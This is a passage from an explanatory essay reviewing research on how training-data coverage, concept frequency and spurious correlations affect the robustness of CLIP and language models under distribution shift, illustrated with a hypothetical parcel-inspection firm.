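| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It was no less accurate on natural images, so it had not become worse at recognising objects in general. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks, but these are unlikely to have contributed to the difference. The two mixtures contain only clear natural images and clear renditions, and models trained on them do at least as well as the one trained on the random sample.

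Adding more photographs did not close the gap. At 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images, the model trained on natural images reached only about 40% of the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition sets. On the two ImageNet rendition sets, its effective robustness was much closer to that of models trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, it was as robust as a model trained on ordinary LAION data.

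The two studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In the 2023 study, CLIP lost 5 points on sketches when its training data had no very similar sketches but still included millions of other renditions. In the later study, it lost about 22 points on renditions when its training data had almost none. Apparently, a model that has seen photographs of teapots and sketches of other things can often recognise a sketch of a teapot. A model that has seen only photographs usually fails on sketches, but its 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance on test sets with between 200 and almost 1,000 classes. Mayilvahanan et al. accept that CLIP generalises slightly to renditions, but much less than researchers had assumed.

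The result supports the coverage view for sketches. The web contains millions of them, which helps a person who uses CLIP to sort cartoons. Domain contamination is a flaw in a test of generalisation, because the test then measures familiarity, but it does no harm to a user whose inputs look like the web's, as the parcel firm's lamplit photographs probably do. If the firm switched to X-ray images of unopened parcels, it would rely on the much weaker ability that the 17.8% measures, unless such images are common in the pretraining data.

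### How many renditions are enough

Because Mayilvahanan et al. had separate collections of renditions and natural images, they could also vary the mixture. They kept the total number of training images fixed and looked for the ratio with the best combined accuracy on both kinds of test. In the body of the paper, they put the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption to the matching figure gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1.

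The published accuracies do not settle which range is correct. The two mixtures in the table above have about 3.4 and 2.6 natural images per rendition, and the average of each mixture's two accuracies rises only from 39.9% for the first to 40.3% for the second. The range in the body of the paper fits the team's other findings better, because natural images improved performance on natural tests far more than renditions did, and fairly few renditions were enough for good performance on renditions. A one-to-one ratio falls within both ranges, so it is the only one that can be taken from the paper with any confidence.

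A second experiment kept the number of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. Photographs therefore teach a model something it can use on sketches, and a small number of sketches makes that knowledge much easier to apply. This supports the coverage view's third premise, that a developer can collect the missing kind of data and add it, but only when the developer knows which kind is missing.

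The team retrained CLIP with only one architecture, on at most 57 million images, and studied only one pair of domains. They argue that the result should carry over to larger models and datasets, because the loss was stable from 4 to 57 million images and Fang and colleagues had found that architecture matters little. That is reasonable, but OpenAI trained CLIP on seven times as many image-text pairs. The team also did not control which objects appeared in each collection. Renditions on the web may show a different mix of objects from photographs, which could account for some of the gain from adding renditions. They left out images that combine both styles, which they expect to be especially helpful for learning to connect the two.

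In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet did worse on datasets that the researchers scored as further from ImageNet. They consider this consistent with domain contamination, though the evidence is indirect. It is also weaker than evidence from retraining from scratch, because fine-tuning tends to reduce robustness anyway, as Andreassen and colleagues showed.

### Distortions that the web lacks

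Retraining is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a model whose training data are secret. The other option is to make test images that the training data are very unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues did this with LAION-C, their set of ImageNet photographs under six artificial distortions. For each distortion, the table compares the highest accuracy among the listed models with that of the 19 people. Each figure is an average over five strengths of distortion, and guessing among the 16 classes would give about 6%.

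| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Digital glitches | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose chat models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

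On the older ImageNet-C, recent models kept most of their accuracy even as the distortions got stronger. But the web is full of photographs with the same faults, so the sceptics are right that ImageNet-C no longer tests novelty. On LAION-C, whose distortions should not be common on the web, the best models still did as well as people or better. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone reached 81.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 19.9% on LAION-C, so newer models have gained an ability to cope with strange distortions.

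How much this favours the transfer view depends on where the ability came from, and web-scale data are not the whole explanation. Two of the models were vision transformers of the same basic size, with ImageNet accuracies of 85.4% and 85.5%. The first had learned from LAION's image-text pairs and scored 36.4% on LAION-C. The second had learned from a larger, 21,000-class version of ImageNet and scored 47.1%. This shows that a model can do fairly well on LAION-C without web-scale data. It does not show that such data hurt, because the models also differed in how finely they divide an image and in other training details.

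The training method may also have made some of the distortions less new than they look. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' strength with covered-up images may come from masked image modelling, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. A photograph covered in 1,200 small stickers resembles the images such a network trained on, even though photographs like that are rare on the web.

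The stickers cover 66% of the object on average at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues found that some models still named the right class when almost nothing of the object was visible, apparently by using what was left of the background. All the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, and many of the models had also used ImageNet in the final stage of their training. The usual link between objects and backgrounds therefore still held, and relying on it did not lower a model's score.

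The LAION-C paper treats difficulty as a sign that its test set is far from the training data, since models that do well on ImageNet-C do worse on LAION-C. But a test can also be hard because it destroys information, and some LAION-C images are close to unrecognisable. If difficulty counts as evidence of novelty, no test that models pass easily could show that they handle new inputs. The paper's other two kinds of evidence, a search of LAION for similar images and a measured distance between the collections, do not have this problem.

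Training on the distortions themselves still helped a great deal, raising one large model's average over all six from 57% to 88%. LAION-C is good evidence that recent models can recognise familiar kinds of photograph under unfamiliar damage, which is one form of transfer. It is not evidence about images that were never ordinary photographs, on which the retrained CLIP did badly.

### Withholding one kind of image at a time

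CLIP's real training data contain many styles. Neither the 2023 study nor the natural-only model shows what happens when a varied collection lacks just one style, as when a user's kind of image is missing from the web. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this at a small scale. They combined a base set of captioned photographs with the drawings and paintings from DomainNet and trained CLIP models on different mixtures of similar size. They always tested on the same classes in the withheld style.

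The model got 19.5% of the test sketches right after training on photographs alone, and 30.1% when the training data also included clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings, but no sketches from DomainNet. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised this to 44.3%, so variety alone produced about 43% of the total gain. This is direct evidence for the transfer view, though accuracy was still well below what the model reached when it had trained on sketches too. The model failed on quick drawings even after training on all the other styles, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to how few features these drawings share with the rest.

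Kempf and colleagues also tested whether sketches of cats help a model recognise sketches of dogs, a question the 2023 study left open. When they added sketches of some classes to the varied training set and tested on sketches of other classes, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without any sketches. They suspected that the model had learned to assume that anything sketched must belong to one of the classes it had seen sketched. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This is a problem for the coverage view, because a web collection might include a style for some objects and not for others, and partial coverage can be slightly worse than none.

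The pattern was similar with two larger base sets, other image networks and a different training rule. But the largest base set had about 12 million pairs, and all the added images came from one benchmark with five non-photographic styles. A web collection has many more styles, and many images that fall between styles.

Repeating this experiment with several hundred million pairs could decide between the transfer and sceptical views. For each of perhaps ten domains, researchers would train one model on photographs only, one on everything except that domain, and one on everything. They would then measure the share of the gain that variety alone recovers, which was 43% for Kempf and colleagues' sketches. If web-scale models are robust because of transfer, that share should rise as the data grow and the other domains multiply. If they are robust mainly because they have seen the test domain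 in training, it should stay about the same. Some of the domains, such as tissue slides and thermal images, should differ from photographs in more than drawing style. These two also come from distinct sources, so they would be easier to find and remove than sketches. The researchers would also have to keep the mix of objects the same across the three conditions, which neither Tübingen study did.

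Mayilvahanan et al. used about 8,000 GPU-hours to train some 28 models on up to 57 million images each. If compute grows in proportion to the data, one run on 400 million pairs would take a few thousand GPU-hours. That is feasible, but thirty such runs would be too expensive for most university groups.

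## How much variety and how many examples a model needs

CLIP did badly on sketches after Mayilvahanan et al. removed nearly all of them from its training data. Web collections rarely lack a kind of image so completely. More often they have a few hundred pictures of what a user cares about, among hundreds of millions of others.

### Counting concepts in five web collections

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much such scarcity matters. They gathered 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For image classification, a concept is a class name, such as "goldfish". For matching pictures to captions or generating pictures from text, it is any noun in the text. They then counted how often each concept occurs in five collections of image-text pairs, ranging from 3 million pairs to the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M, and compared the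 counts with the performance of 34 models trained on those collections (10 CLIP models and 24 image generators).

The counting took three steps:

1. Reduce the words in every caption to their dictionary form and index them, so that a search for a concept returns all the captions that contain it.
2. Run RAM++, a model that tags the contents of pictures, over every image to find out which of the 4,029 concepts it shows.
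3. Count a pair only if the concept turns up in both the caption and the picture.

The third step matters because web captions often describe something other than the picture. The caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of YFCC's.

Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in its number of training examples. This log-linear trend appeared for classification, matching pictures with captions and image generation, and did not depend on the type of network.

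Under such a trend, large gains in accuracy require far more examples. As a hypothetical case, suppose accuracy rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in examples, and a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after training on 1,000 examples of it. Reaching 50% would take 100,000 examples, 100 times as many. Reaching 70% would take 10 million, or 2.5% of all the pairs in LAION-400M.

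A concept with many training pictures is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images, so the trend might only reflect that similarity. To check, Udandarao and colleagues retrained CLIP on LAION-200M without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

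Even with these controls, rare concepts may be harder to recognise however many pictures there are, because the study compares different concepts within one collection. Measuring the effect of more examples requires adding or removing examples of a concept and retraining the model.

### The long tail and Let It Wag!

In every collection, more than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the collection's size. Largely the same concepts were rare in each collection, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although the collections had been gathered and filtered very differently.

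Because of this agreement, improving a model on rare concepts by scale alone takes a lot of data. If a larger crawl multiplies every count by roughly the same factor, taking a concept from 1,000 examples to 100,000 means growing a collection of 400 million pairs to 40 billion. Nearly all the new pairs would show things the model already handles. Searching the web for the concept by name takes far less work.

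To measure performance on rare concepts, Udandarao's team picked the 290 that were least frequent across the collections, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They built a test set called Let It Wag! by downloading 130,000 images and checking the labels by hand. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more than three times as many classes to tell apart. OpenAI's CLIP also scored lower, although OpenAI had capped its training data at 20,000 pairs per search query, which should have made common concepts less dominant.

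Let It Wag! has the same problem with difficulty, since a wormsnake looks a lot like other small brown snakes. Model size also made a difference. Among the larger models, the fitted line had a slope of 1.58, so each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models underperform on rare concepts regardless of scale. That is true of the models they tested, but the slope suggests the gap was closing.

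### Familiar objects in new combinations

Even if a web collection contained every kind of object, it could not contain every combination of them. The 945 objects named in two standard caption datasets make 446,040 possible pairs. If a model learns each object separately and can combine them, it doesn't need examples of every pair.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can handle new combinations of objects it saw in training, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. The team shares three members with the Let It Wag! study and used the same counting method. From the two caption datasets, they picked out the photographs whose objects each occurred in a model's training data but never all together. In the task of finding the right photograph for a caption, 17% to 44% of the test examples qualified, depending on the training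 set. CLIP put the right photograph among its first ten results about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones.

This is substantial evidence against the claim that such models only reproduce what they have seen, but frequency still mattered. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the counts of the objects in each picture with a geometric mean, which multiplies n counts together and takes the nth root. Performance rose steadily with that average and levelled off only when performance was close to perfect. As an invented example, if kettles appear in a million training pairs and ocarinas in 100, the geometric mean for a picture of both is 10,000. Another 9,900 pictures of ocarinas would raise it to 100,000, while the same number of kettle pictures would raise it by about half a percent. The rarest object in a picture therefore limits how well the model does, and Wiedemer's team recommend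 balancing the counts instead of just adding data.

Some combinations treated as new may have appeared in the training data, because the study counts an object as present only if the caption names it. A training picture of a kettle beside an ocarina, captioned "my new kettle", would not count as showing both. The study also covers only which objects are present. Wiedemer's team expects performance to be harder to predict when the model has to work out which object has which property, as with a red kettle on a blue stove.

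### When variety can replace coverage

The small transformers in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* solved tasks from a region left out of training, which goes beyond recombining familiar parts. The tasks lay on a sphere, and the models succeeded once the training tasks extended about 120 degrees from its pole, where 180 degrees would cover the whole sphere.

Each task in this setup is a hidden list of ten numbers, w. The network receives up to 50 worked examples, each with an input x (another ten numbers) and an answer y, the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x. It must then predict y for a new x. Without noise, ten examples are enough to work out w with school algebra. Training determines whether the network learns a general method for solving such problems or a shortcut that works only on the tasks it trained on.

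The shortcut helped when the prompt had only a few examples. Networks trained on a narrow range of tasks then beat least squares, the textbook general method, because they in effect restricted their estimates of w to the familiar range. A network trained on a wide range of tasks performed about as well as least squares everywhere. An ideal predictor based strictly on the training distribution would never estimate a w outside that distribution's range, so the networks generalised beyond it only because they fell short of that ideal.

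The threshold depended on the setting. It was about 135 degrees with noisy answers or yes-or-no answers, and 60 or 135 degrees for a nonlinear version of the problem, depending on how the experimenters sampled the tasks. Besides a wide range, the networks needed a large number of distinct tasks. With too few, they did badly even on tasks like those in training.

A cap that extends 120 degrees from its center, out of a possible 180, covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, not two-thirds, because most of the surface lies near the equator. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, the cap covers 75%. The networks did extrapolate, since the test tasks lay up to 55 degrees beyond the edge of the cap, but no test task was at right angles to everything in training. The paper cites other work in which transformers failed on tasks that were.

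It is hard to say what this implies for web data, because requests to a chatbot and photographs of parcels have no agreed coordinates, so nobody can measure what angle a web collection spans. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) offers a looser condition for language models. In its theory, a model adapts more easily to an unfamiliar task from worked examples in a prompt if pretraining included related instructions and the examples rule out other readings of the task. Repeating examples that fit several tasks equally well does little.

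Some exposure may still be necessary. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning (further training that rewards correct answers) did not extend a reasoning skill to a context absent from pretraining, but it did when about 1% of the pretraining data came from that context. In a collection the size of LAION-400M, 1% would be 4 million pairs, far more than a concept in the long tail gets.

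### Numbers, facts and ciphers in language models

Frequency in the training data also affects tasks that seem to require only a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, and tested models trained on it. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

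Even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile, so appearing in the training data was not enough. Part of the gap probably reflects difficulty, because numbers like 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply. The gap nearly vanished for converting decades to years, which means adding a zero.

For facts, there is causal evidence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. That is about 10 points per tenfold increase, the same rate as in the invented example above.

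Kandpal and colleagues ruled out the possibility that models do worse on questions with few relevant training documents because those questions are harder. People who could consult the relevant text did best on these questions. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had had few, where the model was already poor. The document counts were even more similar across five text collections than the image counts were, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. The team therefore expects little benefit from adding another general source and found it more promising to let the model look documents up.

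A model's performance can depend on how probable the answer is, as well as how probable the task is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text will do better when the text it has to produce is likely, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on simple text puzzles.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
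|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin, by a common or a rare set of rules | 42% | 23% |
| Decode a cipher whose answer is a likely or an unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words to give a likely or an unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a likely or an unlikely sentence in a cipher | 21% | 11% |

People often hide text such as spoilers online with a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. A shift of 12 is no harder but is over 100 times rarer in web text. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 but produced a fluent, unrelated sentence when the shift was 12.

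### Whether newer models still show the effect

The effect has shrunk on rule-based tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the puzzles with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason in steps before answering. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% when using the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second.

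Such scores leave little room for a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. On the ciphers, it did better with the common shift than the rare one, unless the answer was a very likely sentence. Its decoding accuracy also still varied with the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

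Models have improved a great deal in the two years since. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets short programming exercises in deliberately odd languages, such as Shakespeare, whose programs read like stage plays. It counted 684,596 projects tagged Python on the code-sharing site GitHub and 11 tagged Shakespeare. Models solve almost all of the exercises in Python, so the difficulty comes from the language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) finds that recent agents handle such languages by writing programs that produce other programs. This lets an agent turn a rare task into a common one, which a model answering from memory cannot do.

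Facts are different, because a person's date of birth can't be worked out from a rule. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the share of correct answers rose from 5% for subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 52% for those with the most. But errors based on real associations with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that larger models could recall less-cited scientific papers, but that reliably recalling even less-cited ones took disproportionately more capacity. According to the paper, benchmarks that average over common and rare topics overstate reliability on the rare ones.

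Some of the missing facts may be in the model already. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from rarely and often viewed Wikipedia pages and found that leading models had stored the rare ones almost as often, but were much less likely to produce them without reasoning first. Kandpal extrapolated in 2022 that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well. If recall is the bottleneck, better prompting or more reasoning may provide part of the improvement expected from a larger model.

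The effect of rarity also varies between models, so a measurement on one may not hold for another. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three models on 600 subjects, grouped by how many statements the public database Wikidata holds about each. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but the precision of its statements fell from 69% to 62%. Both measures rose for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% in every group.

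### Why larger models learn rarer things

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the dependence on model size. In its simplified model, a network has room for N features, and training keeps those with the highest utility, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task makes up 99% of the training data and another 1%, and that in each task the first feature has a value of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. A feature's utility is its value multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, and its tenth has 0.0099. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01, so it ranks tenth. A network with room for only the top nine features learns nothing about the rare task, and more data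 in the same proportions won't help. The network would learn the rare task's best feature if it had room for a tenth, or if the rare task's share rose to 5%, which would move that feature up to fifth place.

Training makes the problem worse for small networks. A small network adjusts its weights after a rare example, but learning from common examples overwrites the change before the next rare one arrives. A large network has already learned the common tasks well enough that they cause little further adjustment, so it retains what it learned from the rare example and builds on it.

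Huang and colleagues tested this on real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two invented tasks into the pretraining text, one of which was to compare pairs of arbitrary tokens according to a hidden ordering. They varied the frequency from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also did well on held-out pairs, which memorising the training pairs would not explain. Models learned less well when the same total number of examples came in widely spaced bunches.

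These experiments used two short, artificial tasks and models far smaller than today's leading ones, and Huang's team describe them as supporting evidence. They still cast doubt on any fixed threshold for how many examples are enough. The number depends on the model's size and on what else it has to learn with the same capacity, so a count taken from a 2022 model may be far too high for a 2026 one.

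### Auditing models with open training data

An experiment to settle how much frequency matters would combine several things that these studies did separately, including a count of the concepts in the complete training data and a sample of real requests. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the count is feasible. It indexed all the training text of the open model OLMo and counted every mention of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The sample would show how often users ask about rare things. Two-thirds of the concepts in Udandarao's collections are rare, but they could account for half of what users ask or for 2%, and the coverage view depends heavily on which.

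The third is intervention. Researchers would choose rare concepts at random, add natural examples of half of them, and retrain at several model sizes. Accuracy on the boosted concepts should rise by about as much as the log-linear curve predicts if frequency itself limits performance, and by much less if rare concepts are simply harder. Researchers could also train other models on extra examples of related but more common things, such as other small snakes for the wormsnake. If this greatly improved accuracy on the rare concepts, it would favour the transfer view, because it would mean that the number of examples of a concept matters less than the variety of related examples.

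Counting relevant examples would remain the weak point. When Kandpal's team read a sample of the documents their method had marked as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Searching for names also misses reworded versions of the same problem, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that such versions are common. For models whose training data are secret, an audit of an open model can only be a guide. The strong correlations between web collections suggest the same concepts would be rare in the secret data too, unless the developer has rebalanced them.

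## Changes that more varied data may not cover

If an audit finds too few wormsnakes in a dataset, a developer can collect more. Collecting more examples does not close gaps that come from what all the examples have in common, when they were collected, or who decides what the model sees next. The parcel firm could face all three problems in one winter, even if its model had trained on every parcel photograph on the web.

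### Misleading cues that the whole web shares

More varied data helps when a correlation in one source doesn't hold in another, but it helps little when every source has the same correlation, such as the one between sea turtles and the sea.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, separate two reasons why models fail when the data change. One is poor extrapolation, as when a model trained on daytime photographs is given night-time ones. They call this shift out-of-support, because the new inputs could not reasonably have come from the original source. The other is bias in the training data. In their example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and these proportions reverse in deployment. This shift is in-support because each new photograph could have occurred in training,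 but a model that relied on the setting to tell cats from dogs will usually be wrong.

Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation and not with bias. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier such as logistic regression. Training starts from initial weights, which may be random or pretrained, and changes them in small steps. Each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so if a measurement is zero in every training input, its weight never changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, training ends at

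final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to every training input)

where w* depends only on the training data.

Suppose the parcel firm's classifier computes a weighted sum of two measurements, one for crushing and one for snow on the box. The summer photographs contain no snow, so training sets the weight for crushing to 1.2 from any starting point but leaves the weight for snow at its initial value, say 0.9 in a randomly initialised classifier and 0.05 in a pretrained one. In winter, an intact parcel scores −1 for crushing and 2 for snow. The randomly initialised classifier computes −1.2 + 1.8 = 0.6 and classifies the parcel as damaged, while the pretrained one computes −1.2 + 0.1 = −1.1 and correctly classifies it as intact. Suppose instead that most crushed parcels in the summer photographs lay on one depot's green floor. Floor colour varies in these photographs,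 so training sets its weight regardless of the starting point, and both classifiers learn the same misleading cue.

Real networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang's team checked the rule on altered ImageNet photographs. They made two in-support shifts. In one, they gave the training pictures a tint that matched the class and then broke the match, and in the other, they changed how common each class was. They also made two out-of-support shifts, one with tints that had never occurred in training and one with the pictures turned upside down. CLIP and another pretrained model, both fine-tuned, had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts but almost none to the in-support shifts, however strong the bias. Natural shifts gave a similar result. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, none was more than 1.8 points above the baseline on ImageNet-V2, although the largest had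 been pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of them were far above the baseline on sketches.

Researchers tried to correct this kind of bias by fine-tuning on a small, carefully balanced set of examples. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so a model that learns hair colour from it tends to rely on gender. A CLIP model fine-tuned on CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned the same model on 64 pictures of women, half of them real and half copies with the hair colour edited, and it became both accurate and robust. Pretraining let the model extend the task to men, and the balanced examples removed the bias.

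In these experiments the bias was in the fine-tuning data, which the firm controls. Zero-shot CLIP has no fine-tuning data, so the web collection takes the place of the training data in the formula. This is awkward for the coverage view, because the more completely a collection covers the inputs in use, the more of the remaining shifts are in-support, and pretraining did not fix in-support shifts. A very large collection may contain a few counterexamples to each misleading cue, which could help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention work on language models in which pretraining helped with misleading cues because the models generalised better from such counterexamples.

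The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether CLIP relies on cues of this kind. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers typically designed those benchmarks around cues that ImageNet-trained models rely on, so CLIP could do well on them simply by relying on different cues. Their own test set, CounterAnimal, shows animals in their usual surroundings and in plausible but unusual ones. It covers 45 kinds of animal, according to *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the images. CLIP models did significantly worse on the unusual group across different image networks and pretraining datasets, while the same cues had limited influence on ImageNet models.

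The Waterbirds test places pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land, and landbirds 99.1% of the time on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP's predictions still depended on the background after training on 400 million image-text pairs.

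Photographs of animals in unusual places may differ from those in usual places in more than their background. For instance, the animal may be further away or half hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues alone cannot explain the gaps that the CounterAnimal study reported. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) therefore uses generated backgrounds, such as snow, forest, desert and water, and pairs each one with all 33 of its classes. This separates the effect of background from that of other differences better than natural photographs can, though generated scenes may be unfamiliar to a model for other reasons.

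Larger models and better data may reduce the effect of misleading cues. Wang et al. found that both still helped on CounterAnimal. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling a true example from a misleading one. It also found that such cues affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers, though CLIP did worse with ambiguous words such as "crane". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models and got a less encouraging result when two cues were misleading at once. Its harder test, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures in which both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, suggest whether a car is a city or a country type. The study scored each model on the subgroup where it did worst. The table gives the rank correlation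 of each score with model size and with training set size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour (one cue), worst subgroup | Car type (two cues), worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, got 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst subgroups of cars, where guessing would give 50%. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of the image network. The larger versions did better on the cars in 12 of 26 comparisons and worse in 13, so their average loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size hurts and better evidence that it doesn't help.

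Sarridis and colleagues' results on data are more favorable to the coverage view. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on their worst subgroups, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two collections were used to train different networks, which may explain part of it. When they compared networks of the same type at the same image resolution, models trained on larger and better curated collections still tended to do better.

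Training models to resist some misleading cues can also help them resist new ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 such cues from questions about real pictures and found that even the best of 15 large vision-language models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped models resist cues that were not in the examples, but it lowered their overall performance. That drop is to be expected, since the background of a picture is usually good evidence of which animal it shows.

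### When the correct answer changes

The parcel firm's January rule about dented corners is a concept shift, and a short argument limits what any model can do about one. Let q be the share of photographs whose correct answer changes, and suppose that the mix of photographs stays the same. A model that always gives the same answer to the same photograph cannot be right about those photographs both before and after the change. Therefore

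error before + error after ≥ q

If dented corners alone decide the answer for 10% of the photographs, a model with a 2% error rate in December will have an error rate of at least 8% in January, whatever data it trained on. The December certificate put the error rate below 3.2%, so the January rate is above 6.8% with the same confidence. A model that followed the old rule more closely makes more errors under the new one.

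Including the new rule in the model's input can remove this limit. A language model that receives the January policy along with the photograph has a different input than it had in December, so the change becomes a covariate shift. Varied training data may help with that shift, because pretraining data contain many rules and many examples of people applying them. Someone still has to notice that the rule has changed and write it down.

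A change of place works the same way. The date 03/04 on a shipping label means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. A model can learn both readings from web data, but more labels will not help it determine which one applies to a particular parcel. That depends on where the parcel came from, which a photograph of the label may not show.

When facts change over time, training on more old text could make a model's answers worse. If 10,000 training documents name a company's previous director and ten name the new one, the model may well give the old name. This is an inference from Kandpal and colleagues' results on how document counts affect recall, as they did not test facts that had changed.

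Wang and colleagues generalise this point in their 2026 paper on agentic systems. They argue that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply an answer that is absent from both the model and the data used for the adjustment. This rules out the popular method of adapting a deployed model to new inputs without labels. The parcel firm's January photographs look exactly like its December ones, so without labels they contain no sign of the new rule. Wang and colleagues recommend systems that can look things up, use other software, check their answers and pass a case to a person. Such a system stays current without retraining if it consults a source that somebody updates every day.

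They sketch their argument, and they call their formal proposition, that outside resources extend what a model can do, "tautological by design". They also leave open whether retrieval beats a model fine-tuned on new data. But they do explain why these failures are hard to catch. A language model asked about something it has no data on tends to give a fluent, confident answer rather than an error message.

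The tabular study by Rubachev and colleagues comes close to measuring a concept shift in a pretrained model. TabPFN's forecasts of 2024 flight delays got worse as its context held more records from 2020, as one would expect if the same route at the same hour had a different typical delay during the pandemic. But the mix of flights presumably changed too, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the change in typical delays.

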